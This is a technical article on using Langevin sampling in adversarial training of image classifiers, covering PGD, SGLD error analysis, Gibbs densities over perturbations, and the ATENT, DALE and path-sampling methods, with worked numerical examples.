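# Langevin sampling of adversarial perturbations and model parameters in robust training

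## Adversarial training and Langevin sampling

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each input to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong its output is, and the model learns from the altered version. Langevin sampling, which comes from statistical physics and Bayesian statistics, draws random points from a probability distribution by moving uphill on the logarithm of the density and adding Gaussian noise at every step.

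Adversarial training usually finds one altered input per example and one set of parameters. Random sampling can replace either search, and Langevin steps are suitable because they use gradients that the searches already compute.

### The worst input within a small distance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to raise the model's loss or cause the model to make a mistake. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A single gradient step that moved each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the network's accuracy to 6.4%.

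To say what a model should withstand, one has to fix which changes count. For a clean input x with label y, the allowed set S(x) holds every x' within a distance ε of x. For images the common choice of distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, which makes S(x) a box: each pixel may move up or down by ε independently of the rest. Mądry and colleagues then pose training as a min-max problem over the parameters θ:

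min over θ of E [ max over x' in S(x) of L(θ, x', y) ]

The expectation E is over examples (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed input with the highest loss. The outer minimisation fits θ to the inputs it finds. Ordinary training omits the inner maximisation. This formulation is attractive because if the inner maximum is small, no allowed attack can cause a high loss, including attacks nobody has thought of. However, gradient search on a neural network isn't guaranteed to reach that maximum, so a low loss found by the search doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

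The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of S(x) and repeats, K times, the update

x' ← Π( x' + η · sign(∇L(θ, x', y)) )

where the gradient is with respect to x' and the arrow means "replace the left side by the right". The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so each pixel moves by exactly the step size η. Π then moves the result to the nearest point of S(x), which for a box means clipping any pixel that has strayed by more than ε. (The name says descent although the loss rises, because the method descends on the negative loss.) On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on pixel values from 0 to 255.

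After the search, the trainer takes an ordinary gradient step on θ, using x' as the training input. By Danskin's theorem, this step follows a descent direction for the full min-max problem if the loss is continuously differentiable and x' is a true maximiser. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence for the procedure is empirical. The loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training, and the resulting CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. These results date from 2017, but they illustrate the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

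Adversarial training can fail if the inner search is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network against a one-step attack with a large ε, it overfitted to the narrow range of inputs that the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. In a related measurement, the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the box. This spread matters more for sampling, because one input can have many distinct perturbations that are nearly equally harmful, and each run of PGD passes only one of them to the training step.

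### Posteriors, and why they call for samples

Something similar is true of the parameters, since many settings of θ may fit a dataset about equally well. Bayesian statistics keeps track of all of them. It begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over parameters before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the model gives to each of the N training labels:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · p(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · p(y_N | x_N, θ)

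The result is the posterior, the distribution over model parameters given a prior and the training data. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, L is the negative logarithm of p(y | x, θ), so the log posterior equals the log prior minus the summed training loss, plus a constant. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights therefore finds the posterior's peak. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, object that finding only the peak gives no measure of parameter uncertainty and can overfit.

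A Bayesian prediction instead averages the model's output over the posterior, which requires an integral over every possible θ. This integral can be approximated by summing over a grid of parameter values or by averaging over random draws. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches. With n grid points in d dimensions, the error of the trapezoid rule shrinks like n^(−2/d), while the error from averaging n independent random draws shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension. The grid is far better for one parameter, the rates are equal at four, and random draws are better beyond that, by a wide margin for a network with a million parameters.

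Sampling from the posterior is itself hard, because the formula above gives the density only up to a constant, which is another intractable integral. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing this constant by building a chain, a sequence of points in which each depends on the one before. The chain is designed so that its long-run distribution is the posterior.

### The Langevin step

Langevin dynamics supplies such a chain for any density p with a computable gradient. In continuous time it follows the equation

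dX = ∇log p(X) dt + √2 dB

where B is Brownian motion, a random path whose displacement over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. The first term pushes X towards higher density and the second scatters it. The √2 sets these in balance. Drift carries probability uphill at a rate p · ∇log p, which is just ∇p, and noise of this strength carries it downhill at the same rate. A population of points spread according to p therefore stays spread according to p, and under fairly mild conditions a population that starts elsewhere converges to it. The unknown constant drops out, because the gradient of a logarithm does not depend on it.

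A computer has to take finite steps. Over a short time η the drift moves X by about η∇log p(X), while √2 times the Brownian displacement is Gaussian with variance 2η. Hence the Langevin step:

x ← x + η ∇log p(x) + √(2η) · z

with z a fresh standard Gaussian draw each time. The factor 2 in the variance is not a tuning choice. Multiplying the variance by a number τ makes the chain target a density proportional to p^(1/τ) instead, flatter when τ exceeds 1 and sharper below it. That number is the temperature, and at zero the step becomes plain gradient ascent. (Papers differ in how they write the step size. Welling and Teh's is twice the one here: they multiply the gradient by half of it and use the whole as the noise variance.)

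A one-dimensional case shows the difference in behaviour. Let the loss be L(x') = 5 − x'²/2, which peaks at zero, ignore the allowed set, and let the target density be proportional to exp(L(x')). This target is the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope of the loss at x' is −x', so with η = 0.5 gradient ascent halves x' at every step. The Langevin chain halves x' and then adds noise of variance 2 × 0.5 = 1. Starting both at 3, with one illustrative set of noise draws:

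| Step | Gradient ascent | Noise | Langevin chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | −0.4 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +1.1 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.38 | +0.3 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.19 | −1.6 | −1.04 |
| 5 | 0.09 | +0.7 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.05 | −0.9 | −0.81 |

Gradient ascent settles on the peak of the loss and stays there. The Langevin chain gets near the peak about as quickly, then keeps moving around it, visiting points more often where the loss is high. Together these points describe the region of high loss, though the last one alone is a poor estimate of where the peak lies.

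### Minibatches and the factor N/n

For a posterior over θ, each Langevin step needs the gradient of a sum over all N training examples. Welling and Teh proposed computing it on a random minibatch of n examples and scaling up, which gives stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With step size α on the parameters:

θ ← θ + α [ ∇log p(θ) − (N/n) · Σ ∇L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) ] + √(2α) · z

where Σ adds up the n examples of the batch. A batch holds n/N of the data, so on average its gradient sum is n/N of the full one, and the factor N/n restores the right size. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100 the factor is 500. Leaving it out does more than slow the chain down. The prior would then count in full and the data as though there were only 100 examples, and the chain would sample a much wider distribution than the posterior. Much training code averages the loss over the batch instead of summing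 it, in which case the correct multiplier is N.

Without the last term, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a penalised loss. The two algorithms differ by one line of code, and much of the theory is about how much effect that line has.

Welling and Teh first tested SGLD on a toy model with two parameters and 100 data points, whose posterior has two separate peaks. Using batches of one, they recovered both peaks accurately after 10,000 passes through the data. They then applied SGLD to independent components analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, and to logistic regression on a dataset of 32,561 observations with 123 features. In the regression, with batches of 10, accuracy on held-out data levelled off in less than one pass, though accuracy is a looser check than the shape of the posterior. They conceded that the method is "not a silver bullet" and estimated that,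 at a step size small enough for proper sampling, the chain needs on the order of N/n steps, or one full pass through the dataset, to cross the posterior once.

### Two errors and a correction that few use

A practical Langevin chain does not sample exactly from its target distribution, for two reasons. The first is discretisation error, which arises because each step treats the gradient as constant even though it changes during the step. The second is minibatch noise, the random error in the estimated gradient, which adds to the noise that each step injects deliberately.

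For the table's Gaussian target, which has variance 1, *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) gives the chain's long-run variance as 2/(2 − η) with exact gradients. At η = 0.5 the variance is 1.33, so the chain in the example spends about 39% of its time more than one unit from the peak, instead of the correct 32%. At η = 0.1 the variance is 1.05. If the gradient also has random error with variance σ², the formula becomes (2 + ησ²)/(2 − η). For σ² = 4, this gives 2.67 at η = 0.5 and 1.26 at η = 0.1. Smaller steps reduce the errors from both step size and gradient noise, but they also make successive points more similar, so the chain explores the distribution more slowly. Above η = 2 there is no long-run distribution in this example, because each step overshoots the peak and lands farther away than it started.

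An exact remedy for discretisation error has existed for decades. The Metropolis correction treats the Langevin step as a proposal to move from x to x*, and accepts the move with probability

min( 1, p(x*) q(x | x*) / [ p(x) q(x* | x) ] )

where q(b | a) is the density with which a Langevin step from a lands at b. After a rejection the chain stays put and counts its current point again. The resulting chain has exactly p as its long-run distribution. The trouble is the ratio p(x*)/p(x), which for a posterior requires the loss on the whole training set at every step. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, call this impractically expensive for large datasets, and it would wipe out the saving from minibatches.

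SGLD therefore drops the correction. Welling and Teh argued that the rejection rate tends to zero as steps shrink, so dropping the correction makes little difference to a chain with ever smaller steps. Minibatch noise also becomes negligible relative to the injected noise, because its contribution to the variance of a step scales with α², while that of the injected noise scales with α. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) made the argument rigorous in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*. They proved that, under suitable conditions and with step sizes that decay to zero slowly enough, step-weighted averages along the chain converge to posterior averages. Vollmer and colleagues point out that, in practice, people run SGLD for a limited number of iterations and do not take the step size to zero.

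The harm from a fixed step depends on its size relative to the dataset. Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied the common practice of setting α to a constant divided by N. The injected noise then has variance proportional to 1/N, while the minibatch noise, after the N/n scaling, does not shrink as N grows, so the injected noise hardly matters on a large dataset. Brosse and colleagues prove that the long-run distribution of SGLD approaches that of plain stochastic gradient descent, and show in a regression example that it stays a fixed distance from the posterior even as the posterior narrows. Supposed posterior samples collected in this regime could therefore reflect little more than the noise of ordinary training.

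Minibatches can still be worth using. In *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) make the step as small as a chosen accuracy requires and then compare total computation. Full gradients need less computation only when the dataset is small, below roughly 100 examples for an error of 0.01 (up to constants), and the batch is a small enough share of the data. Paulin and Whalley show that the bias shrinks in proportion to the step size if the gradient error has a bounded fourth moment. If only its variance is bounded, the bias is guaranteed to shrink only in proportion to the square root of the step size, because rare, very large errors do disproportionate damage. All three of these analyses assume a log density with a single peak and curvature bounded away from zero. A neural network's posterior does not meet these assumptions,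 so for deep learning the results are better read as warnings about what can go wrong even in the easy case than as guarantees.

### Where sampling can enter

A Langevin chain can replace either search in the min-max problem. In the inner search, it updates x' instead of θ, sampling perturbations from a density that is higher where the loss is higher. The DALE training algorithm in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) does this by replacing PGD's ascent steps with Langevin steps. The sources of error differ from those in sampling θ. The target depends on the loss on only one example, so the gradient is exact (unless the network itself is random), with no N/n factor or minibatch noise. A Metropolis correction would not need a pass over the dataset either, though each rejection would use a gradient pass without moving x'. However, the chain must stay inside S(x),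 and because it restarts for each input in each batch, it can take only a few steps in practice.

In the outer fit, SGLD replaces gradient descent on θ, and the update uses the perturbed inputs x'ᵢ instead of the clean xᵢ. One chain runs throughout training and moves downhill on the loss, with noise, and the trainer keeps a set of parameter vectors from along the way instead of only the last one. Both errors apply in full. Unlike in ordinary Bayesian inference, the data on which the posterior depends also change as the chain moves, because the attack recomputes the perturbed inputs for the current θ.

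## The probability distribution over perturbations

Before a Langevin chain can replace PGD's search over x', someone has to choose the density that the chain should sample. The usual choice is a Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to the exponential of a score divided by a temperature. If the score is the loss and x' must stay in the allowed set S(x), the density is

p_τ(x') = exp( L(θ, x', y) / τ ) / Z for x' in S(x), and zero elsewhere

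where Z is the integral of the exponential over S(x). Training then minimises the average loss under p_τ instead of the largest loss in S(x).

The temperature τ controls how strongly p_τ favors perturbations with higher loss. If one perturbation's loss exceeds another's by τ, its density is e ≈ 2.72 times as high. As τ grows without limit, the density ratios approach 1 and p_τ becomes uniform over S(x), so training amounts to adding random noise to the inputs. As τ approaches zero, the ratios grow without limit and the probability concentrates on the perturbation with the highest loss.

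Suppose an input has only five possible perturbations, with losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The table gives the probability of each at several temperatures.

| Loss | τ → ∞ | τ = 4 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 13.4% | 1.8% | 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 14.5% | 2.4% | 0.09% | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 16.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 21.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 34.7% | 80.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
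| **Expected loss** | 1.54 | 2.07 | 3.51 | 3.95 | 4 |

The expected loss is already close to the worst case at τ = 1, but this result does not carry over to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the most harmful perturbations fill a tiny share of the box S(x). Suppose the loss is linear across the box, every pixel value matters equally, and the worst corner raises the loss by 5. Each pixel value can then change the loss by only 5/3,072, or about 0.0016. This is so small compared with τ = 1 that the distribution of each pixel value stays almost uniform, and the loss rises by only about 0.003 on average. Raising that average to half of the maximum requires a temperature of about 0.0009. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dimension of the input and the scale of the loss.

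### Keeping the perturbation close to x

Methods differ in how they confine x'. The ATENT algorithm of Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, subtracts a quadratic penalty from the score. With c for the weight of the penalty and τ = 1, its density is

p(x') ∝ exp( L(θ, x', y) − (c/2) · ‖x' − x‖² )

with a cut-off that sets the density to zero wherever the loss exceeds a fixed bound, so that the integral stays finite. A very large c puts all the probability on x itself and gives back ordinary training. Jagatap and colleagues describe the opposite limit, c → 0, as a uniform contribution from all points, but the factor exp(L) is still there, so high-loss points still count for more.

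They also treat c as the counterpart of the radius ε in PGD, but the correspondence is loose. At an interior peak of the penalised score, the gradient of the loss equals c(x' − x), so the distance from x is the length of that gradient divided by c. With one value of c for the whole dataset, inputs move further where the loss is steeper.

*Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary that shifts the whole data distribution within a limit on the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square displacement that turns one distribution into another. This limits the average squared displacement, so the adversary can move some inputs further than others. Replacing the limit with a penalty separates the problem into one maximisation per input, of the loss minus a quadratic penalty. A quadratic penalty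 therefore suits a limit on the average, while a hard boundary suits a limit that applies to every input separately. A strong penalty also makes sampling easier, because the penalised loss has a single peak if the subtracted penalty curves downwards more sharply than the loss ever curves upwards.

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, use the hard boundary, with the density p_τ on a norm ball of radius ε. They interpret this density as a posterior over attacks. The attacker's prior is uniform over the ball, and the factor exp(L/τ) acts as a likelihood that gives more weight to inputs on which the model does badly. They concede that this is not a usual likelihood, since it corresponds to no noise model. Under regularity assumptions, the distribution converges to the uniform distribution over the global maximisers of L as τ → 0, and the training problem becomes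 the min-max problem.

At a positive temperature, p_τ depends on θ, and this affects the gradient. Ding and colleagues show that the gradient of the average loss with respect to θ is

E[ ∇L ] + (1/τ) · Cov( L, ∇L )

with both terms taken under p_τ. The covariance appears because a change in θ alters which perturbations are likely, as well as the loss at each of them. A trainer who draws samples and takes an ordinary gradient step on them leaves the covariance out. That step still follows a legitimate objective, though a different one: E[∇L] is the exact gradient of τ · log of the average of exp(L/τ) over S(x), a soft version of the maximum. In the five-point example at τ = 1 this soft maximum is 2.60, against an expected loss of 3.51. Both quantities run from 1.54 to 4 as the temperature falls.

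Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, write the density as a product of a "victim" density, which is high where the classifier errs, and a "distance" density, which is high near x. A Gaussian distance density centred on x gives the quadratic penalty, and a uniform density on a ball gives the hard boundary. The distance density can also be defined without an explicit formula for distance. Zhang and colleagues train a generative model on rotated, rescaled or distorted copies of x, or fine-tune an existing one on x alone, and use its density instead of the Gaussian. The sampled images can then differ from x at many pixels and still look natural.

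Their targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label, so the victim density is proportional to exp(−loss) for that label. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives the untargeted version, which uses exp(+loss) for the true label. With this sign the exponential could grow without bound, but the paper proves that the density is well defined when pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is continuous.

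A loose distance density may let a perturbation move an image far enough to change its true class. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik sampled from the victim density alone, using an adversarially trained digit classifier, the samples were clearly recognisable digits of the target class. Training on such a sample with its original label would train the model to misclassify it.

### Deriving a density from the worst case

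The densities described so far are design choices. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) instead try to derive a density from the min-max problem, which leads to the DALE algorithm.

They begin by replacing the maximum with a number t, one for each example, and minimising t subject to the constraint that L(θ, x', y) ≤ t for every x' in S(x). The smallest t that satisfies all these constraints is the worst-case loss. There are infinitely many constraints, one for each x', so the dual problem attaches a nonnegative multiplier λ(x') to each and considers

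t + ∫ λ(x') · [ L(θ, x', y) − t ] dx'

The terms in t add up to t · (1 − ∫λ). Unless the multipliers integrate to exactly 1, a minimiser could push this to minus infinity by its choice of t. The multipliers must therefore form a probability density, and once t has dropped out, what remains is

max over densities λ of ∫ λ(x') · L(θ, x', y) dx'

An awkward search over points has become a search over densities in which the objective is linear, however irregular the network. For densities with a finite squared integral, Robey and colleagues give the solution as

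λ*(x') = max( 0, L(θ, x', y) − μ ) / γ

Here μ is a threshold, and perturbations with a loss below μ have zero probability. Above μ, the density is proportional to the loss minus μ. The constant γ makes the density integrate to 1, and choosing γ fixes μ. In the five-point example, with sums in place of integrals, γ = 4 gives μ = 1. The perturbation with loss 4 has probability 3/4, the one with loss 2 has probability 1/4, and the expected loss is 3.5.

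Rewriting the maximum loss as a maximum of average losses over densities is exact in the sense that no density has an average loss above the maximum, and for a continuous loss, a density concentrated tightly around a maximiser can bring the average arbitrarily close to it. But an ordinary density reaches the maximum only if the maximisers fill a region of positive volume, which one would not expect of a neural network's loss. The formula for λ* corresponds to a problem with a cap on the integral of the squared density, which stops λ from narrowing to a point, and γ reflects how tight the cap is. For example, if the loss rises linearly from 0 to 1 along an interval of length 1, then γ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0 and an average loss of 0.67. With γ = 0.02, the density covers only the fifth of the interval where the loss is highest, and the average is 0.93, reaching 1 only in the limit γ →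 0.

Robey and colleagues conclude that solving the min-max problem does not require finding a worst-case perturbation. This is true if one accepts an approximation whose error depends on γ. The attacks are spread out because of the cap, not because the search is over densities. The adversary of Cheng and colleagues also optimises over distributions, yet its best response moves each input to a single point. Adding an entropy term, which rewards spread-out densities, also prevents narrowing but gives a different density. Maximising the average loss plus τ times the entropy gives exactly the Gibbs density p_τ.

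The last step of the derivation is heuristic. The constants γ and μ are not known in advance, and γ may be so close to zero that λ* covers almost none of S(x). A Langevin chain would also have no gradient to follow where the density is zero. Robey and colleagues therefore set μ to 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss. They call this density an over-smoothed version of λ* and justify it by its performance in experiments. It is a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1 whose score is log L instead of L, and the logarithm makes it much flatter. In the five-point example, the worst perturbation gets 52% of the probability, compared with 81% under p_τ at τ = 1, and the expected loss falls to 2.76.

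### A scale from average to worst

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, work with the same densities but use them to measure robustness. They start from a fixed density u over perturbations, such as the uniform density on the box, and define

‖L‖_q = ( average of L^q under u )^(1/q)

At q = 1 the norm is the average loss under random perturbations. Raising the losses to a higher power gives the large ones more influence, and as q → ∞ the norm tends to the maximum loss. For the five perturbations, the norm is 1.54 at q = 1, 2.06 at q = 2 and 3.41 at q = 10.

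Estimating the norm for a large q is hard, because rare perturbations with a high loss dominate the average and random draws seldom hit them. Rice and colleagues use path sampling, which moves gradually from the easy density u to one that concentrates on high losses. For each t between 0 and q, let p_t be the density proportional to L^t · u, and let z(t) be its normalising constant. The derivative of log z(t) with respect to t is the average of log L under p_t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q gives

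log ‖L‖_q = (1/q) · ∫₀^q E_t[ log L ] dt

The estimator raises t from 0 to q in equal steps, draws one perturbation from p_t at each step, and takes the geometric mean of their losses. To draw the perturbations, Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is related to the Langevin step. It gives x' a random momentum, moves it for several steps using the gradient of the log density, and then accepts or rejects the end point. If x' hits a side of the box, it bounces back.

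They applied the estimator to CIFAR-10 networks with three kinds of training, letting each pixel change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ranking of the networks depends on q. Noise training gives the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and PGD training gives the lowest from q = 100 up. Testing only the two ends of the scale would show that the ranking changes, but not where. The result also depends on the estimator. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, random sampling with the same number of iterations gave 1.216 instead of 4.991.

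Even at q = 1,000, the norm is far below the loss that PGD finds. Short chains may explain part of the gap, but the high dimension of the perturbation space would produce a gap even with perfect sampling. If near-maximal losses fill a fraction V of the box and the rest adds little, the norm is about V^(1/q) times the maximum. For example, restricting each of 3,072 pixel values to half its range leaves about 10^(−925) of the volume. With V that small, the norm at q = 1,000 is about 12% of the maximum. In a second experiment, Rice and colleagues perturbed images only by flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, which takes a handful of parameters. In that experiment, the norm for an ordinary network at q = 1,000 was 4.889, not far below the highest loss the sampler found, 5.625.

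They also trained models on the estimates. On MNIST at q = 1,000, training with path sampling led to a loss of 1.646 under PGD, compared with 3.488 for random sampling with the same number of iterations. At q = 10, random sampling did better, with a loss of 3.722 against 5.012 for path sampling. Training on PGD itself gave a loss of 0.270. On CIFAR-10, training was difficult because a reasonable estimate requires many samples.

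DALE's stated density is proportional to L, which makes it the t = 1 member of the family L^t · u. An ordinary gradient step on samples from L^t · u is a descent step on the norm with q = t + 1, so exact sampling from DALE's density would train the model on the q = 2 norm, near the average end of the scale. For the PGD-trained network in the table, the norm rises by only 0.001 between q = 1 and q = 10, so exact samples would be barely more harmful than random noise. If DALE's perturbations are strong in practice, the likely reasons are a temperature τ below 1, which raises the exponent to 1/τ, and the way its sampler moves, rather than the density in the derivation.

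### Who picks the perturbation

An attacker who can compute gradients has no reason to draw from any of these distributions. They will look for the worst perturbation, which may barely affect an average. Suppose one perturbation in a million fools the model. Random noise then causes an error about once in a million trials, while an attacker who can find that perturbation succeeds every time. According to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020), another advantage of worst-case guarantees for algorithms in general is that users need not work out which inputs matter for their application.

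A distributional objective gives a weaker assurance. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir aim at probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model stays correct when the perturbation comes from a stated distribution, in their case a Gaussian around x. They prove a lower bound on it in terms of the divergence between the distance density and the victim density. When one writes out the terms, the normalising constant cancels and the bound becomes

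probabilistic robustness ≥ 1 − (average loss under the distance density) / (lowest loss at any misclassified input)

With cross-entropy, the denominator is at least log 2, or about 0.69, because a misclassified input gives the true label a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.07 under Gaussian noise therefore guarantees correct answers on about 90% of noisy copies, but guarantees nothing about the other 10%, where an attacker would look. Training to lower the bound simply means reducing the average loss under Gaussian noise, and the paper uses importance-weighted adversarial samples to estimate the gradient of that loss.

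That may be the right quantity for many uses. If perturbations come from a noisy sensor or bad weather, no one is choosing them, and the rate of failure matters more than whether a failure exists somewhere in S(x). Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, ask for robustness to most perturbations instead of all, because adversarial training can be overly conservative and lose too much ordinary accuracy. Rice and colleagues add that the worst case may depend on regions of practically no volume. Under Gaussian noise the worst case isn't meaningful, since the noise can carry x' arbitrarily far from x. A defence with a poor worst-case score can also still be useful in practice. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the deterministic defences it tested have close to 0% robustness against attackers with full access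 to the model, but warns against inferring that they have no practical value.

Another reason to train on a distribution of perturbations is that the attacker may not have access to θ. Such an attacker has to use a substitute model, and the worst perturbation for the substitute is usually not the worst for the real model. To the defender, these attacks look like draws from a distribution that favours high losses. This argument does not justify p_τ in particular, because the spread would come from the attacker's uncertainty about the model, not from a temperature that the defender sets. It also fails if the parameters leak.

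The Gibbs density p_τ does not fit either sensor noise or a fully informed attacker well. Sensor noise does not depend on θ, whereas p_τ changes with every training step, and a fully informed attacker corresponds to τ = 0. The density is easier to justify as a training device, because a sampler can find more of an input's nearly equally harmful perturbations to train on than a single run of PGD does.

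## How a Langevin chain produces a perturbed input

The ATENT algorithm of Jagatap and colleagues is the simplest place to start because its update differs from the ordinary Langevin step for its stated density only in one constant in the noise. Other methods change where the chain starts, how it uses the gradient, where the noise enters, or how x' stays near x. Most of these changes also alter the distribution the chain would eventually sample.

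### One chain in ATENT

ATENT has a version for ℓ2 attacks, which limit the ordinary Euclidean length of x' − x. For each training input it works as follows:

1. Add a small Gaussian perturbation to x to get the first x'.
2. Compute ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to x'.
3. Add c(x − x'), which points from x' back towards x.
4. Multiply the sum by η and add it to x', along with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of s√(2η) in each pixel.
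5. Update a running average of the loss, μ ← (1 − a)μ + a · L(θ, x', y).
6. After K rounds of steps 2 to 5, take a gradient step on θ that lowers μ.

Steps 2 to 4 combine into

x' ← x' + η [ ∇L + c(x − x') ] + s√(2η) · z

The bracket is the gradient of L − (c/2)‖x' − x‖², which is the log of ATENT's density up to a constant. With s = 1, the update is exactly the Langevin step for that density. Jagatap and colleagues set s to 0.001 in their experiments, which multiplies the noise variance by s² and so lowers the temperature from 1 to one millionth. At that temperature, a perturbation whose penalised loss is 0.00001 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely. The chain is therefore very close to plain gradient ascent on the penalised loss.

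At the paper's step size of η = 0.25, full-strength noise would have a standard deviation of 0.71 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to obscure a handwritten digit in a single step. The stated density at temperature 1 motivates the algorithm, but the algorithm doesn't sample from it.

With a = 0.9, the running average gives 90% of the weight to the last point of the chain and 9% to the one before it, so training uses roughly one perturbation per chain, as PGD training does.

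The pseudocode averages the loss gradient over the batch but leaves the pull at full strength, which could change the balance between the two. If a programmer implements this by differentiating the mean loss of a batch of 50, each image's gradient is divided by 50. The penalised loss then peaks where it would if the pull were 50 times as strong.

Jagatap and colleagues also give conditions under which the chain converges. If the loss has a bounded slope, the pull toward x dominates far from the data and keeps the chain from drifting away. If the slope also changes smoothly, an existing theorem on Langevin sampling applies. Networks with the common ReLU units have kinks, so they do not strictly meet the second condition, and a chain that converges in the long run may still be far from converged after 40 steps. In the MNIST experiment, the pull on its own shrinks the distance from x by 1.25%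 per step, which leaves 60% of the initial offset after 40 steps, so the chain's position still depends on where it started.

### The version for pixel-wise limits

For ℓ∞ attacks, Jagatap and colleagues first replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the largest change to any pixel. The gradient of this penalty is zero for every pixel except the one that has changed most, so each step pulls back only that pixel. The algorithm failed to converge because many pixels usually have large changes at once.

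Clipping replaces the pull. The chain takes K − 1 unrestrained steps, following the loss gradient plus noise, and clips only in step K, with a limit of 1/c per pixel. Clipping at every step gave worse results. The text describes the clipping as a projection onto an ℓ∞ ball, but the printed formula clips the size of the last move instead of the total change x' − x, so it doesn't guarantee that x' ends within 1/c of x.

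Without the pull or a boundary, the steps follow the gradient of L alone, and exp(L) may not have a finite integral over all x'. ATENT's density avoids this problem with a cut-off on the loss, but no step in the pseudocode enforces the cut-off.

### What signs, clipping and projection do to the density

The earlier one-dimensional loss, 5 − x'²/2, shows what happens when a sampler alters the gradient. The unaltered chain samples a standard Gaussian. Suppose a sampler keeps the usual noise but clips the slope to lie between −1 and 1, or uses only its sign. For very small steps, the long-run distributions are:

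| Slope used in the step | Long-run density | Share more than 2 units from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| True slope | Gaussian | 4.6% |
| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | Gaussian within 1 unit of the peak, exponential beyond | 15.3% |
| Sign only | Exponential on both sides | 13.5% |

Taking the sign of the gradient and clipping it both weaken the force that returns distant points to the peak. Taking the sign also discards the steepness of the loss, so a loss ten times as steep would give the same density. In one dimension, the altered slope is still the slope of some other score, and the chain samples the density for that score. With many pixels, clipping each component separately generally produces a vector field that is not the gradient of any function, and the long-run density then has no simple formula.

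Projection distorts the sampled distribution less. As the steps shrink, the distribution of a projected Langevin chain approaches the stated density restricted to the allowed set. At a finite step size, however, projection moves every pixel that overshoots a limit to exactly that limit. For example, if the target is uniform and the noise in each step has a standard deviation of a tenth of a pixel's allowed range, the pixel sits exactly at one of its two limits about 13% of the time, although this has probability zero under the stated density.

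### Noise inside the sign function

DALE, the algorithm of Robey and colleagues, starts at x itself and repeats

x' ← Π( x' + η · sign( ∇log L + √(2ητ) · ξ ) )

The noise ξ in each pixel has a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|ξ|), which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Robey and colleagues derive the step from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives x' a random momentum. If the kinetic energy is the sum of the absolute momenta instead of the usual sum of squares, the momentum has a Laplace distribution and the velocity is the momentum's sign. This produces both the Laplace noise and the signs in the step.

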